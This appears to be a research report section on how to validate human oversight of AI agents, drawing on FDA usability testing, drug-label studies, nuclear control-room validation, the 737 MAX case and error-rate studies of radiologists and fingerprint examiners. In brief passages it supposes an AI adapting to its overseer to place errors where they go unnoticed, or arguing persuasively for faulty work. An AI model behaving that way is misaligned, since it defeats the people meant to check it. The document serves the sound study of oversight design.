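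The FDA does single out impairments caused by the condition a device treats. Manufacturers should include people with a representative range of these impairments in their tests. For example, diabetes can damage the eyes and nerves, so a test of a glucose meter should include people who have trouble reading the display or handling the strips. A manufacturer may decide not to accommodate such people, but the labelling should then explain what abilities a user needs. The FDA also wants manufacturers to consider, as far as possible, foreseeable use by people they did not intend the device for.

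By the same principle, an AI company could state that its oversight protocol is only for experienced software engineers and leave novices out of the validation test. But if the company knew that novices would use the protocol anyway, the restriction would be a poor reason not to test them.

A small representative sample can easily miss the weakest users. If a manufacturer picks 15 people at random, there is a 21% chance that none of them comes from the bottom tenth of the population and a 46% chance that none comes from the bottom twentieth. Deliberately recruiting across the range of ability makes such gaps less likely, and fits the FDA's wording better than taking the first 15 volunteers.

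The manufacturer's employees should not take part in validation tests, because they could bias the results. The exception is the rare device that only employees use, such as equipment for the company's own service technicians. Specialists at an AI company who review its unreleased models would fit this exception, since they are the intended overseers. They would be unsuitable for testing a permission prompt meant for the public.

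Participants' training must also resemble what real users will receive. If most users will get little or no training, participants should get none. The FDA calls a test "not valid" if participants' training differs from real users'. Time should pass between the training and the test, because people forget what they learn. An hour is sometimes enough, but a day or more may be necessary. An oversight experiment that goes straight from a tutorial to the test questions, as is convenient online, tests people when the instructions are freshest in their minds.

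Several oversight experiments removed their best or worst performers. Doing so in a validation test would break the rule on participants, unless the employer applied the same filter when hiring.

### Why 15 people?

The minimum of 15 comes largely from one experiment. In *Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003), 60 people with varying levels of computer experience tested timesheet software. Faulkner then drew random samples from the 60 and checked what share of the known problems each sample would have found. Some samples of five found 99%, while others found only 55%. According to the FDA's summary, samples of 15 found at least 90% and an average of 97%. Samples of 30 found an average of 99%.

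These percentages are based only on problems that at least one of the 60 participants ran into, so the true share that 15 people would find is probably lower. They also come from a single experiment on office software, which is weak evidence for a rule about medical devices such as dialysis machines. The FDA acknowledges that some types of device need more than 15 participants.

Researchers had proposed formulas for the number of participants needed to find the problems in an interface. These assume that the probability of running into a problem is fixed and known, that it is the same for every participant, and that running into one problem doesn't affect the chance of finding another. The FDA rejects all three assumptions as unrealistic. Its main objection is that people's chances of running into a problem vary considerably with their abilities, knowledge and experience. Manufacturers also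 can't know beforehand how much these chances vary, so the agency settles on 15 participants as a practical minimum and doesn't claim to have calculated the correct number.

The agency adds that problems are harder to find when users are highly skilled, so a test with such users needs more participants. If a confusing screen causes one in ten users to make an error, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 participants will make it. If the participants are so skilled that only one in 50 such users makes the error, the chance falls to 26%.

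This is a good reason to include less capable people when looking for flaws, since each is likely to reveal more flaws. But novices won't reveal every flaw that experts would. The FDA gives the example of an electronic dial that turns the opposite way from the mechanical dials people are used to. A nurse with twenty years' experience of the old dials might be more likely to turn it the wrong way than someone who had never used one. Similarly, experienced programmers could misread an AI agent's request because it resembles a command they have safely approved hundreds of times.

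The FDA's test is designed to find flaws in the interface, not to estimate how often users will make errors. The agency calls it "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise" and sets no numerical pass mark. Even if fifteen people all completed a task without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. A test of this size could therefore reveal that overseers misunderstand a permission prompt, but it could not show that they miss fewer than 1% of dangerous requests.

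### When the FDA wants to see the results

The FDA's newer *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) deals with the narrower question of how much of this work a manufacturer should send to the agency. The FDA issued it in May 2026 and has applied it since 1 August. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) describes a flowchart that leads to one of three categories.

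If a manufacturer modifies an existing device without affecting its interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling, it submits only a conclusion and a brief summary. Otherwise, it looks for critical tasks. If a new device has none, or a modification neither adds nor affects any, the manufacturer explains this in writing. If there are critical tasks to consider, it judges whether the agency needs to see a validation test, based on how complex the interface is, whether similar interfaces have a safe history with the same users, and how well the existing safeguards work. Lenz points out that the 2022 draft lacked this last step and called for a full report with validation data for any new or affected critical task.

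At a town hall in July 2026, FDA staff gave several examples of when a manufacturer must submit validation data. A manufacturer doesn't need to submit it for a simple new blood lancet that retracts its blade after one use, because similar lancets are already on the market. It does need to if it replaces the monochrome screen of an infusion pump's programmer with a colour touchscreen, because the interface is complex and has a history of use errors. The staff also confirmed that the category affects only what a manufacturer submits, not the standard for the test itself.

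### User profiles in the international standard

Outside the United States, many manufacturers follow IEC 62366-1, *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2015), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standard requires a manufacturer to write down an intended user profile, which summarises the mental, physical and demographic traits of a user group, along with relevant characteristics such as occupational skills and working conditions. Users belong to different groups if they differ in ways likely to affect usability, for example in age, culture or expertise.

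The IEC's 2020 edition notes that "less skilled" people, including patients, now use medical devices that are becoming more complicated. But the standard doesn't tell manufacturers to test only the weakest users. Emergo by UL's *2020 Amendments to IEC 62366* (2020) lists a new requirement to state explicitly how participants in the final evaluation represent the intended user profiles. Medical Device HQ's *What is new in the IEC 62366-1 AMD1:2020?* says manufacturers must also justify how they have divided participants into groups. Some manufacturers had been merging groups to test fewer people.

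Companies validating AI oversight protocols face the same temptation. Suppose a company plans to give one protocol to both senior engineers and customer-support staff. If it treats them as a single population, it can recruit 15 people, of whom perhaps three work in customer support. If it treats them as two, it needs 30. Requiring the company to justify its grouping in writing makes it harder to choose one because it requires fewer participants.

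The FDA also recognises ANSI/AAMI HE75, an American standard on human factors in device design. The FDA's 2016 guidance describes HE75 as a comprehensive reference on general principles, design elements and managing the risk of use errors. IEC 62366-1, by contrast, sets out the process a manufacturer has to follow.

### Drug labels and people with low literacy

The FDA comes closest to a rule about the least capable users in its advice on nonprescription medicines. In a label comprehension study, people read a proposed label and apply it to imaginary situations, such as working out a dose for an eight-year-old who weighs 52 pounds. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) quotes a regulation that labels must be understandable to ordinary people, "including individuals of low comprehension".

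Researchers should therefore recruit enough people with low literacy to analyse their results separately. These participants should either be spread evenly across American fourth- to eighth-grade reading levels or have marginal health literacy. Researchers should measure literacy with a validated reading test, because education level is not a reliable guide to it. Testing ability directly could be useful in oversight studies too, since a job title or a spotless record on Prolific is an equally indirect measure of whether someone can catch an AI's errors.

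The reason is that people can buy over-the-counter drugs without seeing a doctor who might notice a misunderstanding, and shops don't check whether customers can read the label. An FDA social scientist quoted in The Tan Sheet's *In Switch Label Studies, FDA Carefully Reads Data On Low-Literacy Consumers* justified including people with low literacy by citing the "real risk" of taking a prescription drug over the counter. The scientist also wanted at-risk consumers in studies of whether people can correctly decide if a drug is suitable for them.

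Still, this is not strictly a least-capable rule. The share of participants with low literacy should match their share of the US population, and the results of the other participants also count. A study may leave out people who can't read English at all.

Unlike the device tests, these studies estimate rates. Researchers choose a target level of comprehension in advance, based on how serious a misunderstanding would be. The study succeeds only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target. Suppose 500 people take part, 100 of them with low literacy. If 70% of those 100 and 95% of the others understand a warning, the overall rate is 90%, with a confidence interval of roughly 87% to 93%. The label would meet a target of 85%, even though three in ten people with low literacy misunderstood it. The FDA asks researchers to report both groups' rates, so a reviewer would see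 the difference, but it does not say that each group must reach the target separately.

The agency also warns that comprehension doesn't predict behaviour. Someone may understand that they should stop taking a drug after ten days and still keep taking it, so a separate study has to test actual use. Likewise, a quiz on the oversight instructions would show whether overseers understand their job, but not whether they still do it carefully at the end of a long shift.

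### How far does the comparison with AI oversight go?

A medical device usually works the same way whoever uses it. An infusion pump, for example, doesn't learn which alarms a particular nurse ignores, but an AI system could adapt to its overseer and concentrate its errors where that person is least likely to look.

Even without such adaptation, companies regularly replace the model behind an unchanged interface. In one example from the FDA's town hall, a company that improves the algorithm in its software for detecting gut lesions, but leaves the interface alone, needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary. This seems reasonable for software that gets better at a fixed task, although doctors might check a more accurate system less carefully. It would be a bad rule for oversight protocols. A new model is a reason to test them again, because a stronger model may make errors that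 are harder to spot, or argue for them more persuasively, as the stronger consultants in Khan and colleagues' experiment did.

AI companies also have more control over their overseers than medical-device makers have over their users. An employer can select and train its overseers, while patients who need a glucose meter will use one whether or not they are good at it. The difference is one of degree, since manufacturers can also restrict a device to trained professionals. But AI companies can make oversight safer by selecting overseers, an option that hardly exists for home medical devices. Their tests therefore need not include anyone as weak as the weakest person who might apply for the job.

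Ordinary users of AI agents are more like people buying medicine in a shop. The developer can redesign the permission prompt, but it can't interview everyone who will see it. The reasoning behind the label studies applies to these users almost unchanged, and a validation test should include enough people with little technical knowledge to report their results separately.

Carelessness is harder to classify. IEC 62366-1 covers mistakes but isn't meant to control the risks of "abnormal use", which includes recklessness, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. An overseer who knowingly approves an action without reading it might fall under this definition. But people can be expected to skim their fiftieth permission prompt of the day, and a protocol that fails when they do is unsafe. The FDA's guidance is a better precedent. In one of its examples, several people skip the disinfectant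 wipe before pricking a finger, despite having read the warning, because "that's just not how I do it". The agency counts this as a use error that the manufacturer has to analyse, and accepts the remaining risk only because a redesign would be unlikely to help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. By that standard, an oversight test should include the results of participants who rush.

Oversight failures are also harder to see than errors in using a device. Anyone watching a device test can tell whether the participant disconnected the line, but an overseer clicks the same button to approve a dangerous action as a safe one. Testers can measure misses only if they already know which actions are dangerous, so they usually have to plant some. This becomes difficult when the AI knows more than any expert the testers can consult.

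Planted errors create a further problem if real ones are rare. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous request in every 1,000. If 15 people each review 100 requests at this natural rate, they will see only one or two dangerous ones between them. If the testers plant ten in every 100 instead, they get plenty of data, but participants soon learn to expect dangerous requests and may become more vigilant than they would be at work. The FDA has faced a similar problem with defibrillators for public use. Each participant should use the device only once in the test, because a second attempt would not show how people perform in a real emergency. Similarly, the first planted error may be the only one that an overseer reviews in their normal state of mind.

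Finally, the device method works best when an error has a cause that designers can remove. For example, if a prompt cuts off the name of the folder that an agent is about to delete, a wider text box will prevent mistakes by novices and experts alike. But a reviewer who doesn't understand a subtle security flaw will miss it however the screen is designed. For errors that remain after every practical improvement, the FDA asks whether the benefits of the device outweigh the risk. To answer the same question about its overseers, an AI company would need to know how often they miss such flaws, and 15 people per group are too few to estimate that rate. The label studies are a better model for that stage, because they set a target rate in advance and recruit enough people with low literacy to measure how that group does.

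## Do nuclear and aviation regulators choose differently?

Unlike people who use glucose meters, reactor operators and airline pilots need a licence, so even the least capable of them have completed long training and passed examinations. Nuclear and aviation regulators therefore face much the same problem as an AI company that screens and trains its overseers. They must choose test participants who represent a group of professionals.

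### Ordinary operators in difficult conditions

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review control-room designs against the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). It is guidance, not law, and its third revision dates from 2012. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) still cites it as the staff's guide for large light-water reactors, the type that makes up the existing commercial fleet.

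In the final test, called integrated system validation, crews handle simulated events, including accidents, in a replica of the control room that reproduces even its noise and lighting. The company seeking approval states in advance which measures will determine whether the design passes, and must resolve any failure on those measures before accepting the design. The FDA's device tests, by contrast, have no numerical pass mark.

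Under section 11.4.3.4 of NUREG-0711, participants should be like the people who will use the control room, which means licensed operators rather than engineers or instructors. The applicant should identify characteristics likely to affect performance, such as skill, experience and age, and choose a sample that varies in them. It should avoid members of the design organisation, participants in earlier evaluations, and crews selected for good performance or greater experience.

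*Integrated System Validation*, an earlier report for the NRC by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997), gives the reasons. Designers may favour their own design and know things about it that ordinary users don't. Highly experienced and motivated participants "tend to perform well with almost any reasonable system", so their success is weak evidence that the system is good. They can make up for a bad design by working harder, which hides the flaw if testers measure only how the plant behaves.

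O'Hara and colleagues recommend a mix of high and low skill in roughly the same proportions as among real operators. They don't suggest testing only the weakest operators or including a larger share of them. They also warn against all-volunteer samples, a warning missing from the 2012 list. Online oversight experiments would have trouble avoiding such samples because their participants choose which tasks to take. The debate judges in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment would also be doubtful choices for a validation test, because all 51 had already practised on the same kind of claims in the consultancies.

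The NRC makes the test demanding through the conditions rather than the choice of people. It wants applicants to validate the smallest crew the plant may run with, as well as the normal and largest ones. In *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel recommend scenarios with multiple equipment failures, periods of fatigue, sudden changes in workload and situations designed to provoke errors. A comparable test of AI oversight would take the smallest team of ordinary reviewers on the rota and give them a long queue of changes, including some faulty ones that the AI defends persuasively.

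Testers also need to match crews to scenarios carefully. If the most experienced crews always get the hardest scenarios, every crew may pass, and nobody learns that the others would have failed. NUREG-0711 tells applicants to give each crew a similar range of scenarios and advises against random assignment, which works only with many crews. If a plant provides six crews, two of them inexperienced, and testers give the hardest scenario to two crews at random, there is a 40% chance that neither inexperienced crew will face it.

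### Practice and the margin for error

NUREG-0711 also says that participants should receive training very similar to that of real operators, but no special preparation for the test scenarios. Before the test begins, the applicant should check that participants' performance has nearly stopped improving. The 192 people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment each answered only four questions after their tutorial, too few to show whether they were still learning.

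Requiring stable performance makes sense for a control room that will stay much the same for years. It suits AI oversight less well if the company replaces the model every few months, because overseers may never get fully used to the current one. A test of people with weeks of practice would then overstate how well the protocol works just after each change. Participants should have about as much practice as overseers will have on the job, including overseers who have just started.

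Even after such training, the NRC expects applicants to leave a margin for error when they interpret the results, because real performance may vary slightly more than test performance. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be. When failures are rare, a small increase in variability can make them much more common. For example, crews might have ten minutes to start emergency cooling and take seven minutes on average in the simulator, with a standard deviation of one minute. If their times follow a normal distribution, about one attempt in 740 will be too late. With the same average but a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes in the real plant, about one in 44 would be too late.

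O'Hara and Wachtel assume that performance is unacceptable until the applicant proves otherwise. If there are too few crews for a statistical test, they suggest judging whether the spread of results leaves enough margin from the pass mark. Small samples are common. In a paper in the NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), O'Hara notes that there was no specific guidance on how many crews to test, that a single plant has few available, and that excluding operators who helped with the design leaves even fewer. An AI company with a small team of specialist reviewers has a similar problem, because those reviewers may well have helped design the protocol they use.

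O'Hara also asks whether results from one country hold in another, for instance when a company validates a standard design in the United States and then builds it in South Korea. The same question applies when a company validates an oversight protocol with British freelancers and then gives it to reviewers in other countries.

A simulator may also leave out the pressure to keep production going, which NUREG-0711 lists among the possible limitations that applicants should document. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues describe an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio where an operator didn't start an emergency cooling method that the procedures called for. The method would have released radioactive water into the containment building and forced a long shutdown for cleaning. A licence shows that someone knows how to intervene, but not that they will do so when it is expensive. An employee who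 could delay a product launch by rejecting an AI's work faces a similar conflict, but a freelancer in a study doesn't.

### Limits on the skill an aircraft may demand

Aviation law instead limits what an aircraft may require of its pilot. The main rule for airliners, *§ 25.143 General* (2014) in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires that pilots be able to move smoothly between flight conditions "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength", including when an engine suddenly fails. A separate rule on automatic control systems, § 25.672, requires that pilots be able to initially counteract certain failures without exceptional skill or strength.

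For small aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires that the approach and landing procedures allow "a pilot of average skill" to land consistently within the published distance. This standard is not equivalent to the first, and neither describes the least capable licensed pilot. A manoeuvre that 60% of pilots can perform arguably doesn't take exceptional skill, but the other 40% would still fail.

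The rule for airliners also doesn't specify whose performance proves that an aircraft complies. If an expert test pilot performs a manoeuvre and judges that ordinary pilots could manage it, that judgement is an informed opinion, but it doesn't measure how ordinary pilots perform.

"Alertness" is the most useful word here for AI oversight, because a protocol that works only if someone reads hundreds of permission prompts with full attention requires exceptional alertness, even if each prompt is easy to understand.

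### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed what can happen when a manufacturer is wrong about how pilots will respond. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, both shortly after take-off, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

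In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately re-trim the aircraft (adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the controls) and follow memorised procedures. These assumptions were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

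Pilots had tried out the failure in Boeing's simulator. The NTSB's report doesn't identify them or describe their experience. According to the report, Boeing simulated the stabiliser's movement without the sensor fault that could cause it. In the real emergencies, the fault also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots in the simulator had a much simpler problem to diagnose. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

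Three airline crews faced the real failure, and each handled it differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight, the captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. The crew completed the flight by trimming manually. On the aircraft's last flight, a different crew countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements but didn't fully counter the last few. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the electric trim but later restored it, after which another automatic movement pushed the nose down.

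The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots' responses. It stressed that it had not analysed the accident crews' actions in its report. The case is therefore weak evidence that Boeing tested the wrong people. The original participants might have struggled too if all the warnings had been present, and even less able pilots might have passed the simplified test. An oversight experiment can have the same flaw if it shows people one suspicious action at a time, when real overseers would see it among dozens of other alerts.

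### Who took part later, and what changed

Airline pilots took part in later evaluations. In December 2019, pilots from American, United and Southwest, along with a crew from Aeromexico, flew simulated emergencies with the updated software (Claims Journal, 2020). The FAA and the Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities then held training sessions with "global pilots (with varied experience in the 737 MAX)" (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2022). Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* describes them as line pilots (pilots who fly ordinary airline services) from US and international carriers. The sessions were meant to evaluate the proposed training, not to estimate how often pilots would fail.

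An independent board also reviewed whether the redesigned system's failures were "reasonably manageable by line pilots", according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Among other things, it wanted manufacturers to consider every warning that could accompany a failure, and the FAA to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots and include those methods in its regulations and guidance. But the basic standard of pilot skill stayed the same. The 2024 Code of Federal Regulations has the same wording on exceptional skill for airliners, and the FAA used it again in a rule for light-sport aircraft, *Control and maneuverability* (2025).

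The redesigned aircraft depends much less on its pilots. The FAA (2020) required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, activates only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to recover. A separate monitor detects and shuts down erroneous commands. Boeing also revised or added eight crew procedures.

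AI developers can similarly rely less on users reacting quickly. An agent that waits for permission does no harm while its user is distracted, whereas one that proceeds unless someone objects within 30 seconds depends on the user being alert. But waiting doesn't help when the user approves a dangerous action, as participants often did in the permission-prompt experiment.

### How the two fields compare

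Because both fields license their professionals, they can leave the general public out of their tests, but licensed professionals still differ, as the three 737 MAX crews showed. The NRC's guidance explicitly excludes hand-picked crews. The aviation rule on exceptional skill doesn't, although the authorities did seek pilots with varied experience for the later training sessions. To allow for variation, the NRC adds a margin to the test results, while the FAA required a redesign that made slow responses less dangerous. A company could do both for its AI overseers, and the redesign would be especially valuable if the company can test only a few people.

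### What could take the place of a licence for AI overseers?

Existing professional licences cover only some of the skills needed to oversee AI. A radiologist's licence shows that they can read brain scans, but not that they will notice when an AI tool has misread one. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't set a required level, so deployers will have to decide what to test.

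An employer could set its own exam, in which candidates review an AI's work containing 50 planted faults and pass if they miss five or fewer. If the faults are equally hard to find, a candidate who misses 20% of faults in the long run has about a 5% chance of passing, and one who misses 5% has a 96% chance. But a candidate who misses 10% would fail almost four times in ten. The exam would also need a limit on false alarms.

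People may be more careful in an examination than at work, so the employer would need to plant occasional faults in their normal work too. It would also have to keep the standard stable. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues warn that a validation sample may stop being representative if the qualification requirements for operators change afterwards. If a company lowers its pass mark to hire faster, its earlier validation results no longer apply to the people it employs.

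Ordinary users of AI agents take no such examination. In the nuclear industry, the NRC's 2026 guidance says that some new reactor designs may involve "no licensed operators or credited human actions" (credited actions are those the safety analysis relies on). Some of these designs use natural physical processes to stay safe without human intervention, so removing the licensed operator doesn't necessarily make the plant depend on an unqualified person.

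An AI developer could likewise give users' approvals no weight in its safety analysis and rely on technical limits, such as denying the agent access to files it doesn't need. This is hard because an agent often needs dangerous permissions to do useful work. If the developer relies on users' approvals, it should test its least capable users too, for the same reason that drug-label studies include people with low literacy.

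## How much do overseers differ in their error rates?

Testing the least capable overseers separately is worthwhile only if they are much worse than their colleagues. Most experiments on AI oversight can't show whether they are, because the researchers pooled everyone's answers or collected very few from each person. Radiology and forensic science have better data, because researchers in both fields have given difficult cases to dozens of professionals and compared each person's answers with the truth.

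### Radiologists

In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) asked 28 radiologists in Spain to read the same 200 mammograms. Thirty came from women with breast cancer and 170 from women who were still free of it two years later. On average, the radiologists cleared 16% of the women with cancer (misses) and recalled 36% of the healthy women for more tests (false alarms). But individual miss rates ranged from 3% to 37%, and false alarm rates from 15% to 66%. The false alarm rates are probably higher than in everyday screening, because the sample included many healthy women whom the screening programme had recalled.

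A larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), found an even wider range among 140 radiologists who judged chest X-rays for 15 possible findings. Without AI help, their miss rates ran from 7% to 80% and their false alarm rates from about 1% to 19%. The middle half of the radiologists were much closer together, within about 15 percentage points of one another on misses and 4 points on false alarms. Percentiles are better than ranges for comparing studies, because a range depends entirely on the two most extreme people and tends to widen as a study recruits more participants.

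### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners do something similar to overseeing an AI. A computer searches a database for prints that resemble one from a crime scene, and the examiner decides whether each suggested match is right. Accepting a wrong match is equivalent to a miss, and rejecting a correct one to a false alarm.

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They accepted 0.1% of wrong matches, a total of six errors made by five people. They rejected 7.5% of correct matches, but the rate varied widely. One examiner rejected 34%, while 15% of the examiners rejected none. Of the examiners, 65% said they knew of no match they had wrongly rejected between their training and the test.

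Errors can also be concentrated in very few people. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) gave each of 156 examiners 80 wrong matches and 20 correct ones from the FBI's current search system. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 responses to the wrong matches. Examiners accepted the match in 0.2% of these responses, or roughly 20, and one person made most of these errors. Without that person, the study would have reported a miss rate less than half as high.

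Firearms examiners, who judge whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun, show a similar pattern. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. About 80% made no errors on bullets, and about 80% made none on cartridge cases, while a small number of examiners made most of the errors. The average error rate is therefore higher than the typical examiner's and far lower than that of the worst examiners.

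### Equal ability, different miss rates

Overseers' error rates differ partly because some overseers are stricter than others. Two people with the same ability (d′) can have very different miss rates if one of them rejects more of everything.

Differences in strictness alone could account for the entire range of miss rates among the Spanish radiologists. The group's average error rates imply a d′ of about 1.35. With that ability, a radiologist who recalled 15% of the healthy women would miss 38% of the cancers, and one who recalled 66% would miss 4%. Molins and colleagues observed extremes of 37% and 3%. They also found that radiologists who caught more cancers often raised more false alarms, as this explanation predicts. The 28 radiologists may still have differed in ability, because the one with the fewest false alarms may not have been the one who missed the most cancers.

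*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) separates strictness from ability using 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals, where patients are assigned to radiologists almost at random. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also sent more patients home with the disease undetected. If radiologists differed only in strictness, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer cases, so some must be worse at reading the images.

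Radiologists differed widely: 0.2% of all patients went home with undiagnosed pneumonia when the radiologist was at the 10th percentile, compared with 1.8% at the 90th. These rates are much lower than miss rates calculated only for people who have the disease, because they include all patients. Chan and colleagues estimate that ability explains 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia, but 78% of the variation in their patients' outcomes.

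They also found that less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more readily. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, since the radiologists act as if missing a case is nearly seven times as bad as diagnosing pneumonia in a healthy patient. Making everyone diagnose at the same rate could therefore do harm. An AI company could make this mistake by telling a reviewer who rejects far more changes than the others to reject fewer. If that reviewer had been compensating for weaker skill, they would then miss more bad changes.

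Strictness is easier to change than ability. Every reader in the UK's breast screening programme must take regular 60-case tests. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes an optional extra test on features that don't require a recall. The recall rate fell significantly among the 317 readers who took the regular tests before and after it.

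Instructions can also affect what people look for. Code review is the task closest to overseeing a coding agent, and reviewers often miss security flaws. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven. In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) ran an experiment with 150 participants, most of them experienced developers. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when the checklist fitted the flaws in the code. Two reviewers could therefore have very different miss rates because they received different instructions.

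### Reviewers who decline to decide

Many oversight protocols let a reviewer hand off a difficult case to someone else. This can also make error rates misleading, because a reviewer who hands off every case never makes an error.

Forensic examiners have the same option, since they can call a comparison inconclusive. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes an experiment in which professional handwriting examiners and novices tried to tell genuine samples from disguised ones. The professionals were right 73% of the time, wrong 4% and undecided 23%, while the novices were right 80%, wrong 12% and undecided 8%. The guide points out that researchers could have told the novices to answer only when extremely confident, so the difference may reflect caution more than expertise.

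Individual professionals also vary widely in how often they reach a conclusion. Ulery and colleagues' fingerprint examiners reached one on 15% to 64% of correct matches, depending on the examiner. One examiner never rejected a correct match but confirmed only 16% of them. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute differences between examiners to their personal, unstated thresholds for deciding.

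Reported error rates also depend on how researchers count undecided cases. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) criticised a study in which 86 handwriting examiners wrongly matched samples from different writers 114 times. The study divided this by all 3,713 decisions to get an error rate of 3.1%. Excluding inconclusive decisions raises the rate to 3.6%. The gap would be much larger for an overseer who leaves half of all cases undecided, so a study of AI oversight should report how often each overseer leaves a case undecided.

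### How luck makes someone look worst

Suppose 20 reviewers each check ten faulty changes, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing any given fault. There is a 90% chance that at least one reviewer will catch all ten faults, and a 49% chance that at least one will miss five or more. A company might promote the first reviewer and dismiss the second, although they are equally good. With 100 faulty changes each, the best and worst reviewers would typically miss about 12% and 28%, which would still look like a meaningful difference.

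Luck could also explain most of the range of miss rates among the Spanish radiologists, because each miss rate is based on only 30 cancers. If all 28 radiologists had the same long-run miss rate of 16%, the best would typically miss one cancer and the worst nine, for a range of 3% to 30%. Luck would produce a narrower range than this, because the calculation treats every cancer as equally hard to see, when some are obvious and others nearly invisible.

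The false alarm rates are more informative because they are based on 170 healthy women. Luck alone would typically produce a range of about 29% to 43%, much narrower than the observed 15% to 66%, so the radiologists really differed in how readily they recalled healthy women.

Researchers can estimate how much of the spread is real by subtracting the part due to luck. If people miss an average share p of the faults and each person checks n of them, then roughly

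observed variance = real variance + p(1 − p)/n.

For example, suppose reviewers miss 20% of 30 faults on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 6.8 points in the reviewers' true miss rates. The calculation can also show that there is little real variation, as with the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment.

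Ulery and colleagues warn that luck also exaggerates the differences between their fingerprint examiners, but it doesn't account for all of them. Their totals imply that each examiner's false alarm rate, the share of correct matches they rejected, is based on about 35 comparisons. If every examiner had the same 7.5% chance of rejecting a correct match, only about 7% would have made no such error, but 15% made none.

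The same examiner can also give different answers on different days. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the examiners on 25 pairs of prints they had seen about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated roughly 90% of their decisions, but when they had wrongly rejected a match the first time, they repeated the error in only 30% of cases.

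A small test can miss real differences between overseers as well as show false ones. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* reports that ten physicians each identified between two and four of nine cancers on scans. The differences between them weren't statistically significant, and the paper suggests that the difficulty of the scans mattered more than individual expertise. That may be true, but nine scans are too few to detect differences in ability unless they are very large.

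Comparisons are also unfair if some people get harder items than others. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, criticises individual error rates from the fingerprint studies for this reason, because examiners received different sets of prints. It recommends item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's ability and each item's difficulty together. Under this method, an examiner who fails on prints that nearly everyone gets right receives a lower score than one who fails on prints that most examiners get wrong.

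Employers can rarely get enough data on error rates from ordinary work. *Look how far we have come* reports about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in rich countries. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see only 40 to 75 cancers, and it can take years to learn which ones they missed. Serious faults in an AI agent's actions may be much rarer, which is another reason to test overseers with planted faults.

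### Do credentials predict error?

Experience is a poor guide to error rates among people who are already qualified, which makes it hard to identify weak overseers from their CVs. Molins and colleagues found no significant difference between radiologists who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year and those who read fewer. The seven of their 28 participants who were residents or rarely read mammograms missed about the same share of cancers as the others, but raised more false alarms (44% compared with 34%). Among Ulery and colleagues' fingerprint examiners, years of experience did not correlate significantly with either accuracy or false rejections. Certified examiners reached conclusions more often than uncertified ones, but their error rates were not significantly different.

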